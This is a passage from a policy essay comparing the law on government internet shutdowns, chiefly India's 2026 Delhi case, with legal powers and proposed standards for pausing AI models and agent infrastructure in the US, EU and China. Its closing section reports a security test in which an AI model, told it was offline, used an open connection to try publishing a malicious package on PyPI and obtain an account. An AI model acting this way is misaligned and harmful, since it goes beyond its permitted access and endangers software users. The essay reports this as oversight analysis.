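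Because of that qualification, the direction, read literally, allows officials in Delhi to block a website but not to cut mobile data, even if they follow the 2024 Rules. The Information Technology Act covers only the blocking of particular websites, and IANS does not mention the Telecommunications Act, the source of the power to suspend a whole network, among the exceptions. The judges may not have intended so strict a limit after one urgent hearing, and the Solicitor General had already assured them that service was back and would continue.

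The government evidently saw the risk. The court moved the next hearing from 13 to 15 October, as Jain (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Adjourns Delhi Protest Matter To October 15*, and Mohan filed his reply on the 14th. Business Standard's *Govt apologises to SC over October 10 Delhi curbs, denies wilful defiance* (2026) reports that he apologised unconditionally and denied any deliberate disobedience. He wrote that the police had asked for a one-day suspension, that officials had processed the request lawfully and considered it proportionate, and that the suspension had not affected Wi-Fi or broadband. He asked the court to drop the contempt notice and to change its order of 11 October so that the government could suspend the internet when necessary, subject to the statutory safeguards.

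Many newspapers led with the apology. The home ministry objected on 15 October that this was misleading, because anyone who answers a contempt notice must begin by apologising. IANS's *Oct 10 protest curbs* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the government and the police had fully complied with the law. The apology is therefore no evidence that the government thought it had done anything wrong. It also does not end the case, as Open Magazine's *Delhi Protest Contempt Row* (2026) notes. When the hearing on 15 October was due to begin, the judges had not accepted Mohan's explanation or decided whether to change their order.

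The contempt case concerns the order of 9 October, which was about trains, so officials could not have disobeyed it by cutting mobile data. The government also has a reasonable defence on the trains, since the court had forbidden only a complete halt and the Solicitor General said that as many trains as usual had run. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown* that a separate petition asks the Supreme Court to examine the shutdown itself. The judges could use that petition, or the request to change the order of 11 October, to apply the 2020 test to a shutdown under the new Rules.

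The government would have a stronger argument than in most Indian cases, because the order covered one day, one part of one city and one kind of connection. It was narrower than the statewide ban in Gujarat in 2015, and officials seem to have expected questions about its scope.

The government's case is weakest on necessity. With 41,000 security personnel on the streets and most of the nearby metro stations closed, it would have to explain what cutting data added. Mohan cited the police's experience at the CJP's protest of 20 July. But the home ministry issued one of its suspension orders that day, so the judges should ask whether mobile internet was on or off when the trouble began. If it was already off, the episode is evidence that a shutdown does not prevent trouble.

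The two Delhi shutdowns also show how little the Review Committee can do about short orders.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | About 1.5 km | 4 km |
| Approximate area | 7 sq km | 50 sq km |
| Length | Six orders in seven days | 24 hours |
| Latest date for the first review | 22 July | 14 October |
| Why service returned | The protest ended | The order expired |
| Ruling on legality | None, petition withdrawn | None by the morning of 15 October |

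In July, the review committee's deadline fell five days into the shutdown, on a day when the ministry issued another order. In October, it fell four days after service had returned. The October shutdown covered seven times the area of the July one. The committee could in theory have told the ministry after July to keep the next order small. If it did, the ministry ignored it, and if it approved the July orders, its reasons are not public.

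Mohan's request to change the order of 11 October is reasonable up to a point. The judges gave their direction in an emergency sitting, relying on an assurance, and a permanent ban on using a power that parliament has granted would need a fuller hearing. But if the court simply restores that power "subject to statutory safeguards", the government will again operate under the Rules it says it followed on 9 October. The court could attach conditions that are easy to meet, such as requiring the ministry to publish each order before the shutdown begins and list the alternatives it rejected.

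### The case for secrecy

Governments have a serious argument against publishing everything. Publishing an order that names the group the police are watching, or explains how they learned of its plans, may endanger an informant and help the group adapt. Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of a shutdown, as in the bomb example.

US courts considered a version of this argument in litigation over Standard Operating Procedure 303, a 2006 protocol under which officials and mobile operators can shut down wireless networks in an emergency, for instance to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. The protocol includes questions for checking that a shutdown request is genuine. In August 2011 San Francisco's transit agency cut mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest. The agency acted on its own, but the incident drew attention to the federal protocol. The Electronic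 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the text in 2012 under the Freedom of Information Act.

The Department of Homeland Security withheld nearly all of it. The act exempts law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of "any individual". A district judge ruled for EPIC in 2013, reasoning that the department had to identify the individuals at risk with some specificity. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling in February 2015. The judges held that the department did not have to name anyone in advance, because a bomber who could interfere with a shutdown would endanger whoever was near the bomb. They sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the department could safely release parts of the text. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

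The appeals court was probably right about the verification questions. If a bomber learned how operators confirm that a request is genuine, he might impersonate an official and get the network switched back on. But the same document may also describe who can request a shutdown and on what grounds. It is hard to see how knowing this would help a bomber, and the legality test requires a public law to settle both matters.

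The American ruling also gives governments little basis for resisting India's publication duty, because that duty covers orders, not operating manuals. Everyone in the area already knows that the phones have stopped working, so publishing who signed the order, which law it relies on and when it expires reveals nothing that a rioter could use. Where the reasons contain sensitive details, Ramana's ruling of January 2020 already lets the government ask a court for permission to redact them. In a true emergency, the government could publish the order an hour after the shutdown begins.

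Secrecy is also harder to defend when governments withhold orders that are unlikely to contain sensitive intelligence. West Bengal's government, for example, withheld an order about cheating in school exams. Officials probably leave such routine orders unpublished because publication is inconvenient and they face no consequences for skipping it.

### Judgments that governments ignore

A safeguard also depends on whether the government complies when a court rules against it. Several of the African rulings came years late, and some had little effect. Togo's authorities restricted access again in 2025, despite the ECOWAS Court's 2020 order not to do so. Guinea's authorities restricted Facebook, WhatsApp and other platforms again within a month of the same court's ruling against them in October 2023.

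Regional judgments may still have some effect, despite these two cases. Togo's government cut off the internet in 2017, but in 2025 it slowed the connection and blocked particular services, and the ruling may have contributed to the change. Governments might also have ordered more shutdowns if nobody had ever won a case. Still, an order not to repeat a shutdown is weak when the court cannot fine anyone for disobeying it and the victims must start a new case that may take another three years.

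National courts can do more because they have power over people and companies in the country. After the military coup in Sudan in October 2021, the authorities cut mobile internet nationwide. On 9 November, a court in Khartoum ordered the operators to restore service. When they did not, it ordered the arrest of their chief executives, and service began to return on 18 November. In Zimbabwe, operators restored full service promptly after the High Court's ruling in January 2019.

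The judges in Sudan and Zimbabwe gave named companies specific instructions during the shutdowns. In India, the Supreme Court's 2020 rulings mostly imposed general duties on governments to publish, review and reconsider their orders, and a state that neglected these duties faced no particular consequence. The contempt notices of October 2026 came closer to the Sudanese approach. The Home Secretary had to answer within days for restrictions imposed that weekend, and his ministry felt it had to ask the judges for permission to use its shutdown power again.

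The law could also make publication a condition of an order's validity, so that an unpublished order lapses after a few hours and operators must then restore service. Under India's Rules, an emergency order already lapses if the home secretary does not confirm it within 24 hours. A publication condition would give an official who wanted the network to stay off a reason to publish, and nobody would have to sue first to find out which order to challenge. It would be stronger than the central database of suspension and review orders that Maheshwari and Daka propose. The database would help researchers and petitioners, but officials who ignore the present duty to publish could also fail to upload their orders.

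## Legal powers to halt AI systems today

A judge applying the legality test to a pause order would first look for a law authorizing the order. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law for pausing agent infrastructure as a whole. Both have powers over parts of it, and in June 2026 the US government used a disputed one, which led to two leading AI models going offline worldwide.

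### The American export order of June 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. On 30 June it announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

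This was in effect a pause order, because any agent that relied on Anthropic for either model lost access to it. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice, effective immediately, that one company needs a licence for a certain export. It can issue these letters without a judge's approval, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government did not disclose the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later.

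Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that neither of the two provisions the department cited fits well. The first is a regulation on military intelligence in a fixed group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

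It is also doubtful that answering a prompt is an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users only send and receive text, and never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

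The department's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on a huge number of another model's answers to copy some of its abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing this to compiled software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from compiled software, yet the rules do not treat giving the software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is persuasive. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in January also weakens the department's case. It would extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

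Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but to cut off every foreign user entirely, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest, a point the two sides disputed.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had broken through Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. A judge testing suitability would ask why, since a hacker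 could switch to one of those models.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left no order for a judge to suspend. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department violated the constitution or acted outside its powers altogether, which makes what counts as an export even more important.

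The government has also built a system for reviewing models before release. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers would give officials access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, the Center for American Progress notes. In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

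A voluntary framework gives nobody the power to halt a model. But a company that remembers the June letter may treat a request to delay a release as an order, much as telecom operators have obeyed officials without a signed order. An unpublished framework also fails the legality test if officials use it to restrict anyone.

### The President's emergency power over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. He may close wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. In both cases he must judge the closure necessary for national security or defence, but he does not have to prove this to a court first. The power to close wire facilities ends six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier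 if Congress decides.

The radio power could plausibly cover mobile masts and satellite links, so the President could cut mobile service in an emergency well short of war. AI services run mainly in data centres connected by cable, so they would fall under the stricter wire power, if Section 706 covers them at all.

Congress defined wire communication broadly, to include the facilities and services "incidental to" sending signals by cable. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre's network connection is such a facility, and that closing it would stop the models inside. This argument seems right for the cables but is much weaker for the models, because running a model is computing, and sending signals is incidental to the computing, not the reverse. Section 706 therefore gives the President a way to cut off a data centre in wartime but a poor basis for ordering a company to stop serving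 agents. Cutting off the data centre would also take down whatever else runs there, possibly including hospital records and payroll systems.

No President is known to have used Section 706 against the internet, so no court has ruled on such a use. Congress added the power over wire communications in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and judges may well hesitate to read it as a general power over AI.

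### European powers over systems and models

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats a dangerous AI system much as other EU laws treat a dangerous toaster. National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that take unsafe products off sale, deal with most systems. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
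2. If it does not, the authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.
3. If the operator fails to act, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.
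5. If somebody does, the Commission consults both sides and decides whether the measure was justified, under the procedure in Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024).

An authority that needs to act quickly can set a period of one day, but it must first find a breach, and for now there are few rules to breach. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until then, an authority may find that a system is dangerous but be unable to cite a breach.

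The European Commission's *Article 82* covers only high-risk systems that comply with the AI Act but are still dangerous, so it probably has little use before the postponed rules apply. A general-purpose agent that started sending strangers' money to the wrong accounts might be neither high-risk nor in breach of the Act. The authority would then have to rely on other laws.

The amendments also moved some cases from national authorities to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office's exclusive powers now also cover AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and banking.

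The Commission can also act against the general-purpose models on which many systems run. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*, text as it stood after the July amendments). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the delay for high-risk systems did not affect them. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

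Withdrawal or recall is the harshest measure the Commission can request, but it has the loosest conditions. Before it requests steps to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the Union. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition and no maximum duration, and the article does not require the Commission to publish its request. EU judges would still require the measure to be proportionate, as they do for everything the Commission does, and a provider could ask them to suspend it while they heard the case.

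The Act also gives model providers a right to be heard, by extending to them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance (Springlex, 2024). Under that law, an authority must normally state its exact grounds and give a company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it may act first and hear the company afterwards. Customers whose businesses depend on the model have no such right, although a recall could hurt them more than it hurts the provider.

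### Court-ordered restrictions under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, has a more demanding procedure. Under Article 51(3), a national regulator can ask a court to restrict users' access to a service temporarily, on these conditions:

- The regulator has exhausted its other powers, and the infringement continues and causes serious harm that no other law can prevent.
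- It has required the company's management to draw up and carry out a plan to end the infringement, and the company has not done enough.
- The infringement involves a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety.
- The regulator has normally given interested parties at least two weeks to comment in writing.

The company and anyone else with a legitimate interest may take part in the court case. The restriction lasts four weeks. The judge may let the regulator renew it for further four-week periods, up to a limit the judge sets. Before each renewal, the regulator must consider how many users have lost access and whether they have adequate alternatives.

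This procedure comes closer to the UN human rights office's conditions for shutdowns than India's 2024 Suspension Rules do, because a court decides beforehand and outsiders can argue against the order. But even a diligent regulator would need several weeks to complete the steps, so the procedure suits cases where a company persistently tolerates serious crime, not emergencies where an agent suddenly starts attacking hospitals.

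The procedure also applies only to intermediary services, such as internet access, messaging, cloud hosting and online platforms. It is unsettled whether a chatbot that writes its own answers counts as an intermediary service. Help Net Security reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened a case against X, the platform where sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot had appeared.

### China's suspension powers

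China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked by technical means. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident, if the State Council approves. This ordinary shutdown power would stop AI agents in the area along with everything else on the network.

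The main powers in force differ most in how much an authority must show and to whom:

| Power | Who acts | What it must show | Time limit | Publication and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | A risk and a breach of the Act | None fixed | Notice to the Commission and member states, which may object |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | None fixed | No duty in the article to publish, review by EU courts |
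| Digital Services Act, Article 51(3) | A court, at a regulator's request | A continuing infringement involving a crime that threatens life or safety | Four weeks, renewable | Two weeks for comments, then a court hearing |
| US export letter | Commerce Department | A national security reason, which it judges itself | None fixed | Confidential, with narrow court review |
| Section 706, wire communication | The President | Nothing beforehand, but he must proclaim a state or threat of war | Six months after the war or threat ends | Public proclamation, no scheduled review |
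| China's generative AI rules | Regulators | A serious or uncorrected violation | None fixed | Ordinary administrative appeal |

### Bills before the US Congress

Several American proposals would replace the improvised export order with an explicit power, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

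The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This reverses the burden of proof in the three-part test, since a model stays off the market until officials are satisfied with it. Requiring approval is easier to defend for a new model than for one already in use, because nobody depends on the new model yet.

The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would already have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Without standards, developers may struggle to predict what would lead to a suspension, and judges may struggle to rule that officials had gone too far.

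The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It also includes an emergency power to stop a model that poses what Rep. Sara Jacobs calls a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors also promise due process.

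The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that this is too long to wait for the safety measures. Until then, the Secretary could also halt models without most of the standards and evaluations that would show whether a halt was necessary. Congress could fix this by putting the evaluators in place before the halting power takes effect.

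Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower bill from July that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down "or otherwise limit" its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The "otherwise limit" wording is useful because it expressly authorizes officials to choose something milder than a shutdown. But the bill leaves a federal cybersecurity agency to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers, so the scope of the power will be unclear if the agency writes vague rules.

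Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The government would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The draft, last edited on 29 September, is unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties and time limits. Among the American proposals, it has the clearest independent check before a halt.

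Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Whether that is true depends on the June export order. If the Commerce Department really can withdraw a model by letter, a court hearing is an extra obstacle; otherwise, the draft would give the government a power it now lacks.

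The stronger criticism is that the word "imminent" could force a judge to refuse an order when officials have good evidence that a model will help someone build a weapon but don't know when. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a high threshold, since an order could stop its main products. But it has already lost two models because of a letter, without a hearing, so it is reasonable for the company to want a judge to review such decisions first.

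State governments may act before Congress does. California announced proposals in November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Halting a model and halting shared infrastructure

Nearly all the AI-specific powers target one system or one model, but many systems can depend on the same model, so an order can affect far more than the party it names. An order under Article 79 against a single company's travel-booking agent affects that company and its customers. An order under Article 93 against the underlying model could stop thousands of unrelated agents across Europe, even though the Commission would send it to only one provider.

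| Part of agent infrastructure | Powers that could reach it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Article 93, US export letters, most of the American bills | Agents can switch to another model |
| Computing | Section 706 in wartime, the Digital Services Act against a cloud host | Neither targets AI |
| Tool gateways and identity systems | The Digital Services Act, if the service counts as an intermediary | Their legal status is unclear |
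| Messaging | Telecom suspension laws such as India's, Section 706, the Digital Services Act | People lose the service too |
| Payments | Financial sanctions and orders by banking regulators | Sanctions normally name particular people, companies or countries |

An order to a provider also does not affect copies of a model that other people already have. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so a recall would stop new downloads from official sources but leave existing agents running.

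American sanctions law reaches further than export law in covering cloud-based services. The Treasury has already used it to restrict Russia's access to them, the Harvard Law Review essay notes. But the statute behind many sanctions protects "informational materials", which may include an AI model's answers. The statute is also aimed at foreign threats, so it would be a strange basis for pausing agents run by Americans for Americans.

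The EU has a more direct power over shared computing in the financial sector. Under its law on digital resilience in finance, regulators can, as a last resort, make banks and insurers temporarily stop using a technology supplier that is critical to the sector. A bank that ran its agents on that supplier's cloud would have to pause or move them, while customers outside finance could keep using the supplier. Limiting the power to one industry reduces collateral effects, but regulators must still consider the effect on the banks' own customers.

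A government that wanted to halt all AI agents at once would have to combine several powers or cut the network itself. A shutdown under an ordinary statute would affect all the infrastructure that depends on the connection, along with everyone else who uses it. India's Telecommunications Act lets officials suspend service to a "class of persons", and they might try to describe agent operators as one. But an operator's agents often run in a data centre in another country, beyond the reach of an Indian telecom company.

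### When a company pauses its own service

The June order covered only foreign nationals, so as far as American users were concerned, a private company had suspended its own service.

When an AI provider suspends access to its own model, it acts under its contracts with customers. These usually allow suspension for reasons such as security, legal compliance or misuse, though larger customers may negotiate notice periods or refunds for downtime. The three-part test for shutdown orders binds governments, so a provider does not have to show that its pause was necessary and proportionate. It can switch off a model on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court, which is often an advantage because it can see its own logs and act within minutes.

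Other laws limit a company's power to suspend a service. In the EU, consumers who have paid for a digital service can claim a price reduction if it does not work as promised. A dominant company may break competition law if it refuses to supply customers without an objective reason, so pausing a dangerous function for everyone is legally safer than pausing it only for a rival's agents. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about why or when it suspends them.

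The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give a user specific reasons when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms, but it does not clearly require a provider to give such reasons when it switches off a model for everybody.

These rules assume that the company made its own decision to pause. If an official threatened it into pausing, American constitutional law applies regardless of the contract. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still use persuasion. An official can warn a provider about a dangerous flaw and ask it to pause, but mentioning the company's pending licences in the same phone call would probably count as coercion. In practice, a customer would struggle to prove that such a call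 took place.

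## Which standard should govern a pause of AI agent infrastructure

A legislature that wanted to give officials a power to pause agent infrastructure would have to decide when they may use it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay on the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models, puts the issue as who may throw such a switch and on what evidence. Four standards answer that in different ways:

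| Standard | What would justify a pause | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Full human rights test | A specific threat that no narrower measure would adequately meet, and a benefit that outweighs the harm | An official, whom a judge can overrule |
| Precautionary product safety | Reasonable grounds to think the service is dangerous | A regulator |
| Automatic triggers | A measurement that passes a limit fixed in advance | Nobody at the time, because software applies the limit |
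| Court order | Proof of imminent catastrophic harm | A judge |

### The full human rights test

No published proposal seems to apply the three-part test to agent infrastructure, so the argument for applying it is an inference from the shutdown rulings. A pause mostly affects people who have nothing to do with the threat, and the authority owes them an explanation of why it could not avoid stopping their work. Judges also already know the test, so they would not have to invent one during an emergency.

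At the necessity stage, officials would have had to explain to a judge why the June export order could not allow limited access from the first weekend. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, two weeks after the order and four days before lifting it. Officials may have needed that time to vet people.

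Some security writers want a similar standard but don't mention human rights. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes graduated remedies. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards might require only a patch and monitoring, while a moderate risk of misuse would lead to narrower access and more logging. Officials could temporarily restrict a high-risk model whose safeguards people can bypass, but only an acute national security threat would justify an emergency order. The government would bear the burden of proof at every level.

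The main objection is that much of what agents do, such as reordering printer paper, has little to do with expression. In India, a business that owns such an agent could rely on the constitutional freedom to trade, but other countries protect trade less, and their judges might review a pause of these agents only lightly.

### A precautionary standard

Product safety regulators can usually act before anyone has been hurt. A California Assembly committee analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report on why this is difficult for AI: early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The best reason to err towards caution is that the provider holds the logs and test results, so a regulator who must prove everything first may never be able to act.

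A British MP has proposed a power to shut down an AI system, or a data centre running one, on "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone has compromised the technology. According to NEPIC, a British industry group, officials would also need grounds to think it likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic similarly proposed in June 2026 that governments be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

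Both proposals lower how certain officials must be but still require the feared harm to be serious, which is sensible. A standard that lowered both would be hard to defend, because officials could order a shutdown whenever somebody found a vulnerability. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that every AI model has vulnerabilities that need patching, just as all software does.

Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, quotes the legal theorist Robert Alexy's rule that a heavier interference with a right requires greater certainty about the facts used to justify it. Under this rule, a well-founded suspicion might justify suspending one plugin for a day but not every agent for a month. Bilchitz also warns courts against stating a strict test but accepting weak evidence that the government has met it. A legislature that wants a lower threshold for short or narrow pauses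 should write one into the law.

### Automatic triggers

US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. No official has to order these halts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues for similar circuit breakers among AI agents, in tiers that run from limits on a single agent to a pause of all non-essential activity.

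*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this could work across companies. Monitors would measure how closely agents' actions move together, such as many switching marketplaces at once, and would slow or pause the agents if the pattern looked unstable. A mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade would give providers and regulators more time to respond.

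Automatic triggers are faster than official orders. They are also fair in a way that orders may not be, since everyone can know the rule beforehand and a minister cannot aim it at a company he dislikes.

Some experimental evidence supports limits on individual agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested AI trading agents against a fake headline and two price shocks. A preset rule that halted any agent that had lost 3% of a full position kept the agents from making either price shock worse. The rule froze an agent's holdings instead of selling them, so the halt did not itself push prices down. But the trades were simulated and the rule stopped agents one at a time, so the results do not show that pausing a whole population would help.

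A population-wide trigger needs a number that tracks harm, and agent infrastructure has no measure as simple as a share price. Badly chosen limits can also make things worse. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after traders appeared to rush to sell before trading stopped. An attacker who knew the limit for agents could stage a small incident to trip it and take everyone else offline.

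### A court order on proof of imminent catastrophe

Anthropic's draft bill from October would set the highest bar. A judge in Washington could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that the injuries must be severe.

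The argument for asking a judge first is strongest when officials may have a grudge. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Rasser writes that an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity in the June order, although his argument does not depend on it. Even if officials were right about the danger, a judge's approval would have largely removed that suspicion.

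*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes AI safety advocates' angry response to the draft bill. The draft sets a higher standard than the "significant risk" that Anthropic had proposed four months earlier.

The draft's harm threshold is a further problem for agent infrastructure. If 8,000 compromised agents each stole $1,000, the total would be $8 million, less than 1% of the threshold. Under this standard, nobody could order even a ten-minute pause to stop the thefts.

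### Where the comparison with shutdowns holds

A pause of AI infrastructure most closely resembles a network shutdown in its collateral effects. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access to Anthropic's models in June, told a court that the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The think tank CEPA points out that the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks, but the shutdown also hurt people who defend computer systems. Similarly, a network shutdown during a riot can stop residents from warning each other.

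The state may also withhold the information people need to contest an order. Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company was in much the same position as the petitioners in the Kashmir case, who had to challenge orders they had not seen.

With agents, however, companies hold much of the evidence and may not share it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A government that bears the whole burden of proof therefore needs the power to demand logs. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they disclose can trigger enforcement.

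Temporary measures can persist for both network shutdowns and AI pauses, though the evidence about AI is thin. The June order had no fixed end and lasted 18 days, while the Kashmir shutdown lasted more than 550 days. Officials probably face the same incentive in both cases, since they are blamed for lifting a restriction too early but usually not for lifting it too late. An open-ended order also gives officials something to bargain with, which is one reason the Atlantic Council wants emergency orders to expire.

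### Where the comparison fails

Agents have no right to free expression, but their users do, so a pause that stops a campaigner's agent from translating leaflets restricts the campaigner's expression. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects speech in the United States, may give a model's outputs some protection without ruling out regulation.

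People who lose their agents can still phone, publish and protest. A pause should therefore normally count as a milder interference than a blanket shutdown of the same length, and a judge could reasonably accept one in response to a less serious threat. This analysis depends on how much people rely on agents, and it would be wrong for someone who cannot see the screen and uses an agent to read it aloud.

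Harm can also spread faster through AI agents. A rumour does harm only after people read it and act on it, but an agent can send thousands of payments before an official can respond. This is a good reason to let someone order a pause before a judge approves it. It does not justify a long pause, because officials can use the same logs that reveal the attack to check every hour whether the pause is still needed, whereas India's Review Committee has five days for its first review of a shutdown.

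The most important difference between a network shutdown and a pause of AI agent infrastructure is that finer controls may exist for the pause. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, would require large AI companies to be able to suspend a single account, user or "use pattern". The department would also have to consider requiring them to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

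Officials cannot assume that such controls will work. In June Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. *How to Count AIs* points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. An order to suspend the agent that caused the harm might therefore leave its copies running.

### The package that was online for an hour

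A real incident better illustrates what might prompt a pause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for hidden information in a fictional company's network. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

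The model found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried to get money for a phone number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider.

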